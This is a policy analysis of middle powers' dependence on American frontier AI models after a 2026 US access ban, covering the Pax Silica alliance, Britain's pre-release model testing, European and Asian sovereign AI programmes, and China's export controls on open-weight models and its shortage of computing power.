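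Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. But it also backed a proposal for an American-led coalition to set AI rules, which the lab chiefs Amodei and Hassabis put to Trump and other leaders at a closed lunch on 17 June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, found that nothing binding came of it.

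### Trusted partners and Pax Silica

The lunch was part of the G7 summit in Évian, which began three days after the order. On the first evening, delegates and Lutnick discussed a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites a diplomat who said the partners could be countries or companies.

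If Washington approves access by country, the German government can negotiate for every German hospital at once. If it approves access by company, it can add or drop companies one at a time, as it can with chip buyers in the UAE, which gives each company its own reason to stay on good terms with Washington. The G7 leaders ended the summit by promising closer cooperation on AI's risks and opportunities, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), but announced no scheme.

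The EU then turned to Pax Silica, a group that Washington launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI chips and the minerals they need. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel were already members. France had called the group colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, but the Commission signed for the EU by 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), while the ban on Fable 5 was still in force.

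Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington for the signing. His first request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he came home without even an informal promise, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026, Center for European Policy Analysis). France had dropped its objection after getting a different assurance, that members would not have to copy American export controls on goods such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines.

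The EU kept control of its strongest asset but got nothing on access in return for signing. It might have done better to wait, as Roosevelt might have with Aramco's owners. But refusing also had a downside, because the EU wanted partners who could supply gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. China tightened its controls on both in the same month, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026).

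Access came back piecemeal. In July, the EU was still negotiating with Anthropic for Mythos, but competition between the labs had given it a partial substitute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 only in September, three months after Anthropic's first partners (Bertuzzi, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). If open models trail the frontier by about four months, a three-month wait uses up three quarters of the frontier's lead over them. The lead may be longer in hacking, Mythos's speciality, but by the end of September Anthropic was already giving American organisations a successor, Mythos 5.1.

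Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. In the draft, the department warned the 35 countries that had signed an American declaration on AI that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. The obvious target was a Chinese-led organisation that Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica. In the bargaining model, a buyer gets the best terms when it can turn to either superpower, and the letter would remove that option. Its wording is also broad enough to cover an initiative that middle powers set up themselves. Reuters could not establish whether the department would ever send it.

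In November, Washington tried to widen Pax Silica into a general economic security pact. *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that EU governments objected to its vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. On 15 November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026). That accord concerns keeping technology from China, and no government appears to have won a binding guarantee of access to American models by early December.

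### Britain's early look at new models

Britain, unlike the EU, has a government institute that the leading labs let test their models before release. The AI Security Institute looks for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for ways around a model's safeguards.

City AM's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety* (25 September 2026) reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models first. A senior American official said this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

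Washington soon dropped the request. On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that labs could again share models with the institute before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Neither government has given a reason. One possible reason is that the labs wanted the institute's help finding flaws they could fix before launch. In 1958, British weapons scientists had knowledge worth trading, and the institute's skills may also give Britain something to trade, at far lower cost than a bomb.

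This access is narrower than what Britain's businesses need. It lets the government learn what a new model can do, but advance testing by officials doesn't help a British bank that loses the model. The episode is also weak evidence about how long restrictions on foreigners last. The request was public for little more than two weeks, but the practice was older if the official was right about every new model.

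### Are the fears overblown?

Reiners thinks Europeans have misread the June order, and that officials reacted hastily to a reported flaw with the only tool they had. A White House that wanted to coerce its allies, Reiners argues, would find a way that did not shut down one of America's most profitable companies. The public record mostly supports this view of the motive. Nothing suggests that Lutnick demanded anything from allied governments in return for lifting the ban.

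A hospital still loses its supplier, though, whatever the motive for the cut-off. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* compares it with the American response to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance, and argues that treating allies as adversaries encourages them to treat the United States as one.

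The argument that a cutoff would hurt the United States itself also holds only while labs can't check their users' nationality. Once they can, Washington could cut off only foreigners, with little harm to its own economy. Europeans would then have more reason to worry than they had in June, even if no American official had yet thought of using this power against them.

Reiners accepts that the fear changes behaviour whether or not it is justified, and so wants Washington to guarantee access. The article's claim that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit is too strong. Lutnick withdrew the June order two weeks after the summit, and the news about Britain's institute came out two days before the article.

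### What governments have paid for

A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments are deciding to work with American suppliers where they can and "build around what we can't". The programmes so far aim to build different things.

| Programme | Money | Computing power | Models | Position relative to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU "gigafactories", large shared computing centres | Up to €10 billion public; at least €20 billion private sought | Up to seven sites, at the tender stage in July 2026 | None yet | Depends on who uses the sites |
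| Mistral, France | In talks in June to raise $3.5 billion | Its own European capacity, on Nvidia chips | General-purpose models | Behind the American leaders |
| Noetra, Japan | Investment from 44 companies and organisations | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips planned | Models for robots and factories, in development | Aims at industry, not the general frontier |
| South Korea's national model project | Public support for competing consortia | American processors, Korean memory chips | Four Korean models on Epoch AI's list of notable models in the first half of 2026 | Below the best American and Chinese models |

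The European sums are small compared with what the labs spend. The EU's €10 billion, about $12 billion, would cover roughly seven months of Anthropic's computing for research and future models, and Mistral's $3.5 billion would cover about two months.

The European Commission also published a broader technology package on 3 June. It aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years, about $49 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the five largest American technology firms are spending in 2026. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from, and that only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

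South Korea gets more for its money. Epoch AI counted eight notable South Korean models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The count doesn't measure how good the models are, but no other middle power on this list has a comparable record.

All of these programmes are subject to American law because they rely on Nvidia's chips. But a government that is cut off from new chips feels the effects more slowly than one that is cut off from a model. If the US government refused Japan any more chips, Noetra could keep using its existing ones for years, whereas Anthropic's users lost Fable 5 in five hours. Domestic computing power therefore gives a government more time, even if it doesn't make it independent.

 

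Europe's budgets give little support to the prediction that countries that lose access will pay for alternatives even after access returns. The Commission published its package nine days before the order, so it was not a response to it, and Brookings notes that the public commitment to gigafactories has shrunk since the EU announced them in February 2025. The 18-day outage of a four-day-old model seriously affected too few people to change that. Member states would also have to agree unanimously to new common borrowing, and they are competing to host the sites.

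### The American case against sovereign AI

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, attacked these programmes while the ban on Fable 5 was still in force, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he imagines forty governments each funding a national champion to copy the same product. The champions' home markets are too small, competition wipes out their profits, and the frontier moves before they have rebuilt last year's model. He wants countries to buy from trusted partners and invent something new on top. The United States did this with 5G. It had no national maker of network equipment, so it bought the equipment from allies and built the software and cloud services that run over it.

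The point about forty copies is a good argument against small national models, but a much weaker one against a single model that many countries fund together.

The 5G example is less helpful to the argument. Washington had several allies to buy from, and it shut out Huawei because it did not want to depend on a company under Beijing's control. Europeans now have similar doubts about depending on American suppliers. Helberg also predicts that companies at the frontier will keep "fat margins". If so, countries that only import AI will pay those margins and lose the most in a cut-off, which gives them a reason to want an alternative.

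### Building at the frontier

If the frontier premium is large, a country that loses access to the best models can fully replace them only with a frontier lab of its own. In the earlier example, where the best model is worth 100 a year to a buyer and a free one 20, such a lab is worth up to 80 a year. But the country has to keep spending to stay at the frontier, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that even Meta and xAI, with almost unlimited money, have struggled to keep up.

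If the premium is only 10, the same effort saves very little. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that closing a gap of a few percentage points may not be worth the cost, and suggested smaller models that need less electricity.

Brookings recommends that Japan, South Korea and Europe pursue a narrower target by combining their factory data and robotics to build AI for power grids, railways, hospitals and ports, where a regulator may refuse a Chinese system at any price. Public buyers would commit to purchasing the resulting systems. This could work if the premium on general models is small, because the value would come from data and reliability. It would be riskier if the best general models ran machines better than specialised models did. The proposal would also cost several hundred billion dollars, while current European and national programmes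 could plausibly supply only tens of billions.

### A shared open model, one or two steps behind

Garicano and Saa-Requejo want middle powers to pool money and talent to build a model slightly behind the frontier and publish its weights. The aim is to keep the market competitive and have a fallback if a supplier or its government restricts access. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed after the June order that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Euronews (2026) called a similar idea an AI insurance policy.

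How much the insurance pays out depends on how quickly value falls with distance from the frontier:

| Case | Best free model | Shared model | Loss in a cut-off without the shared model | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small premium | 90 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Large premium, value falls gradually | 20 | 70 | 80 | 30 |
| Large premium, only the best model adds value | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

The shared model is good value in the middle case and useless in the other two. The last row is the condition this report examines, in which only the most capable systems add value beyond what cheap models give. A model two steps behind then adds nothing, however many governments pay for it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo don't believe this condition holds, so their proposal is consistent with their own view. If they are wrong, the shared model fails as insurance in the situation where a cut-off would hurt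 most.

The first row would not hold if Beijing stopped Chinese labs from publishing their weights, because the shared model would become the best free one as the Chinese models already released aged. A ministry that refused to run a Chinese model would also value a trusted one more highly than the table suggests.

Two readers of the essay object from opposite sides. One, who argues that Chinese open models are falling further behind, doubts both a public race to the frontier and any strategy that relies on open models, and would rather Europe build more computing capacity. The other asks why Europe should join a fight that is unprofitable by the essay's own forecast, when it could support companies that use American models and benefit from competition among the labs.

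The cost is also uncertain. Garicano and Saa-Requejo infer that the project is affordable partly from China's private AI investment, which was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $286 billion in the United States. As Brookings notes, the Chinese figure omits much state-directed funding, so a coalition should expect to pay more.

### ASML's machines as leverage

American chips depend on suppliers in allied countries. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korean firms lead in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In the bargaining model, if allies could respond to a loss of 80 by imposing an equal loss on the United States, Washington would have no leverage to demand anything from them.

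A Dutch refusal to sell chipmaking machines would take effect much more slowly than a South Korean refusal to sell memory. Chipmakers already own many ASML machines, which would keep running for years after sales stopped. Every new AI chip needs new memory, so a South Korean refusal would hurt Nvidia within months. It would also hurt Korean companies at once, and South Korea relies on American troops for its defence.

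Brookings advises against using these strengths as a threat, because Washington could respond by restricting advanced chips, tightening cloud contracts or using its security ties. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. No government would start such a fight to save 10 when the premium is small. A large premium might justify one, but the allies would be cutting the supply of chips that run the models they want. These strengths are probably more useful for refusing American demands, which is how France used ASML in June.

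### Importing with guarantees, or importing less

For most middle powers, importing the best models is the cheapest choice as long as they have access. If those models are worth only slightly more than free ones, these countries barely need a guarantee, because a free model would replace most of what they would lose without access. As the gap grows, a guarantee becomes much more valuable to them, but Washington also gains more by breaking it.

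Contracts under the Commerce Department's programme for exporting packages of American AI could include a guarantee of access. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) says the programme could become a main channel for American dealings with other countries on AI. But a clause in a company's contract would not bind the department. Britain learned in 1946 that even a president's promise did not bind Congress, so a law would protect an ally better.

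An ally that does not want to rely on trust could also ask for a copy of a model on its own guarded site, which it could keep using through a cut-off. Anthropic, for example, could not switch off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems. An ally's copy would fall behind newer models within months, and the lab would have to trust a foreign site to protect its weights, so this arrangement suits a defence ministry better than a whole economy.

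Washington might instead let foreigners buy only weaker versions of American models, as it has long done with chips. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes an American policy of guarding the newest generation of chips while selling earlier ones freely, which keeps China about 18 months behind. The same gap would not work for models if open models catch up in about four months, because nobody would pay for an American model that was 18 months old.

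A lab could also restrict a model's abilities instead of selling an old model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would need the identity checks it lacked in June to separate users by nationality.

The weaker version would have to be good enough to stop buyers from building their own models. In the earlier example, a national model was worth 70 a year and cost 10 to run, leaving the buyer with 60. At a price near zero, that buyer would choose an export version worth 80 but would build its own model if the export version were worth only 50. If the free model is worth 90, no one would buy even the version worth 80.

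## China: a state with strong control over labs that trail

Most of the free models that would make an American export version unsellable come from Chinese labs, so the terms on which Beijing lets those labs publish matter to every buyer. China's government has more ways to press its labs than Washington has. But its labs trail the best American ones, by about four months on Mozilla's September estimate and by roughly six on the Silicon Valley consensus that Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

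### What Beijing has done to its labs

- Chips: in September 2025, the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. Beijing later restricted imports of the stronger H200 as well.
- Takeovers: Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, a case covered in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Manus had already moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.
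- Travel: in February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets.
- Registration: since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register certain transfers of AI technology abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first two leading labs to complete the process, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster.
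- State money: in March 2025, funds owned by the city of Hangzhou joined a financing round of more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) for Zhipu, the lab also known as Z.ai.

Manus is the most telling of these cases because its founder had already left China and still could not sell the company without Beijing's consent. An American lab, by contrast, can threaten to build its next data centre abroad, and it can sue the government, as Anthropic did twice.

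The Cairo Review calls this approach steering. A government that can allocate computing power, review a lab's security and place orders through state-owned companies has little need to own the lab. But most of these powers, like the American ones, stop a lab from doing something. The chip restrictions even made the labs' main problem worse.

### Why a trailing lab gives its model away

A trailing lab loses less by publishing its model's weights than the leader would. In the bargaining example with one lab clearly ahead, the labs in second place compete their prices down to cost, so they have little profit to lose by giving the weights away. They may also gain customers, investors and staff.

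*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy at Zhipu, explained why the company opened its flagship model. The model was closed in 2024, but Zhipu's leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek's R1 showed that a lab could become famous by publishing a model and still earn something from access fees. Li added that Americans "just don't accept your API" when the supplier is Chinese, meaning that they won't send their data to its servers, though they may still run the model on their own servers.

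A shortage of chips gives labs another reason to let other companies host their models, since a lab may not have enough chips to serve all its users while training its next model. The arrangement is no longer entirely free. Webster notes that Moonshot and Alibaba now seek a share of the revenue from outside companies that host their models.

The exceptions fit this account fairly well. ByteDance, which has a huge audience of its own, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, held back the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 but published the weights of its top model again with Qwen 3.8. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports that Alibaba's engineers wanted full release while its managers cared more about access fees. A Chinese lab that pulled well ahead of the others would probably face the same disagreement.

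The state has its own reasons to favor open weights. Huawei can tune its chips to a published model without the developer's help. Chinese ministries, banks and the army can run the model offline on classified data. Beijing also hopes open models will give it influence abroad. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will come to accept Chinese technical standards too, and calls this "using technology to carry rules".

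### Encouragement with a brake

In a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping said countries should encourage open source and called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Officials were already talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that month about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Moonshot still published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing allowed it.

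The brake came on 16 October, when two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, sets out the thresholds for large models, as the broadcaster's account described them:

- more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training;
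- more than 2 trillion parameters;
- or a place among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent testers ranked it third among all model families, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). It would have crossed at least two of the three thresholds. The draft exempts K3 because it is already public, but an equally strong successor would need approval. Because the third threshold moves with the frontier, Beijing would keep a say over the Chinese models that compete most closely with American ones.

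China's draft export controls would ban some exports outright, including large models trained on what China classes as core data and agents built mainly for defence or critical infrastructure. The ban would also cover some methods of designing stacked AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Ordinary open-source releases would get simplified licences.

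Foreigners could still use even a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or a paid connection, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Lutnick's June letter, by contrast, forbade foreigners to use Fable 5 remotely. Exempting remote use makes sense for a government that wants leverage later, because a lab can still cut off a customer who connects to its servers.

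Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Approving two labs within a week suggests that officials don't plan to stop releases soon. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in the same Singapore newspaper, argues that officials are making clear that they could stop them.

Webster offers several reasons why Chinese officials haven't restricted open models. They probably don't fear that dissidents will use the models, because the state already watches the platforms where anyone could reach a large audience. A joint American and British evaluation found recent Chinese models well behind the best American ones at offensive hacking. Because Chinese labs trail, a model that does something alarming will probably be American, which leaves Beijing a few months to react. A Chinese model with hacking skills like those of Mythos, or an attack on China that used Chinese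 weights, would be a much harder test of this policy.

### How little computing power China has

| | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 | Huawei, 1.5 million | Nvidia, about 6 million | 4 |
| Speed of the flagship chip | Ascend 950 | B300 | about 7 |
| Total computing power made in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | about 25 |
| AI spending of the four largest technology firms, 2025 | under $40 billion | at least $350 billion | about 9 |

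The first three rows come from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei's main constraint in 2026 is memory. Epoch AI, the research group that published the paper, calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could get at home in 2028, it would still make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. The spending figures are from Cheung and Wang.

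Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that its chips match the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, an older model that Epoch uses as a unit of comparison. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The estimate uses satellite images to count the cooling units, then calculates how much heat they could remove and how many chips the buildings could hold. The range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top figure would be about an eighth of Colossus 2.

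DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that Chinese chips were "rapidly dismantling" the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, according to leaked remarks reported by Cheung and Wang. But he said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and that Chinese factories can't make enough of them. Serving a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training a new one, because a lab can split the traffic among many small groups of chips, while a training run ties thousands together for weeks. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* still treats how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware as an open question.

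Liang also told the investors that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. A two-year gap is hard to reconcile with a Chinese model in third place two months later. Liang was probably describing the effect of the chip shortage, which distillation and clever engineering partly hide. As a founder speaking to investors, Liang also had reason to stress how much money the lab needed.

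### Would a large premium weaken Beijing or lead it to merge the labs?

If only the best models added value, Chinese labs would have almost nothing to sell abroad. Beijing could still give them orders, but it would gain little by threatening to withhold models that foreigners didn't need, and the October controls would protect something that had no buyers. Spending data are evidence against this scenario for now, since Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for most of July's growth in spending on open-weight models on Vercel's gateway.

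Chinese labs would be safer in their home market, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell. A Chinese bank compares Chinese models only with each other. But it would still be worse off than an American rival that had the best model, and the same disadvantage across the whole economy might push Beijing towards drastic measures.

Merging the labs would pool their chips. Suppose China has 5% of American computing power, as Liang said, and five labs in each country share its total equally. If the American total is 100, each American lab has 20 and each Chinese lab has 1. Merging the Chinese labs would raise that to 5, still only a quarter of what each American lab has. This calculation leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be considerable.

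So merging the labs would help, but not enough, and it would have drawbacks. Competition among the labs produced DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and a single lab that chose the wrong design would have no domestic rival to correct it. Officials seem to know that a takeover could also drive researchers away. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese policy documents keep promising better pay, freer movement of staff and support for private firms.

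Beijing could keep the labs separate and still get most of the benefit of merging them by pooling chips. China's latest five-year plan already provides for the state to buy and lease out computing services, and the government is pressing state-owned companies to build more capacity. Officials could then direct scarce chips to whichever lab was doing best.

The same article lists circumstances that might lead Beijing to go further, including a war over Taiwan, a serious accident, or a single lab that became indispensable and resisted guidance. The circumstance closest to a large frontier premium is an American lab crossing a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private firms with other priorities. Even then, the article expects tighter licences and compulsory state access before any seizure. In October 2026, DeepSeek was reportedly raising $15 billion from the internet company Tencent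 and the battery maker CATL, which would be unlikely if the state were about to absorb it.

Some of Beijing's leverage comes from minerals rather than labs. Besides gallium, China dominates the processing of graphite and rare earths, which score 8,649 and 8,100 on Akimitsu's concentration index. A wider gap between American and Chinese models would not reduce this dominance. It may not last, though, because the concentration is in refining rather than in mineral deposits, and other countries can build refineries.

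### Do free Chinese models loosen Washington's hold on other countries?

There is good evidence that countries use Chinese open models as an alternative to American ones. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on it. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises developing countries better access to AI. In the bargaining example, a rival model worth 95 reduced the loss Washington could impose from 80 to 5.

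The June order added to the appeal, and The Cairo Review expects such episodes to speed the adoption of Chinese models.

But downloads are a poor measure of dependence, since they cost nothing and many come from students and hobbyists. The best Chinese models are also weakest at the tasks for which American models are most sought after. A government that wanted Mythos 5 to find flaws in its power grid would find no Chinese model that does this as well.

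A free model also needs chips. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, just holding the model takes 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 H100s. A ministry could afford that, but serving a whole country would take many thousands of chips, and most of the good ones need an American licence. China can't easily fill the gap, because Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide while demand at home exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). By contrast, Washington approved 35,000 chips for the Emirati company G42 in November 2025. If those are B300s, they are equivalent to about 87,500 H100s, slightly more than the whole of Horinger.

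Free Chinese models therefore mostly shift Washington's leverage from models to chips. This matters most to countries with few chips, which are often the ones Beijing's offer is meant to attract. They can use a Chinese lab's own servers, but chips are scarce there too, and Beijing could later cut off access. A country that already has many Nvidia chips is in a much better position, since it can run Kimi K3 on them if an American lab withdraws.
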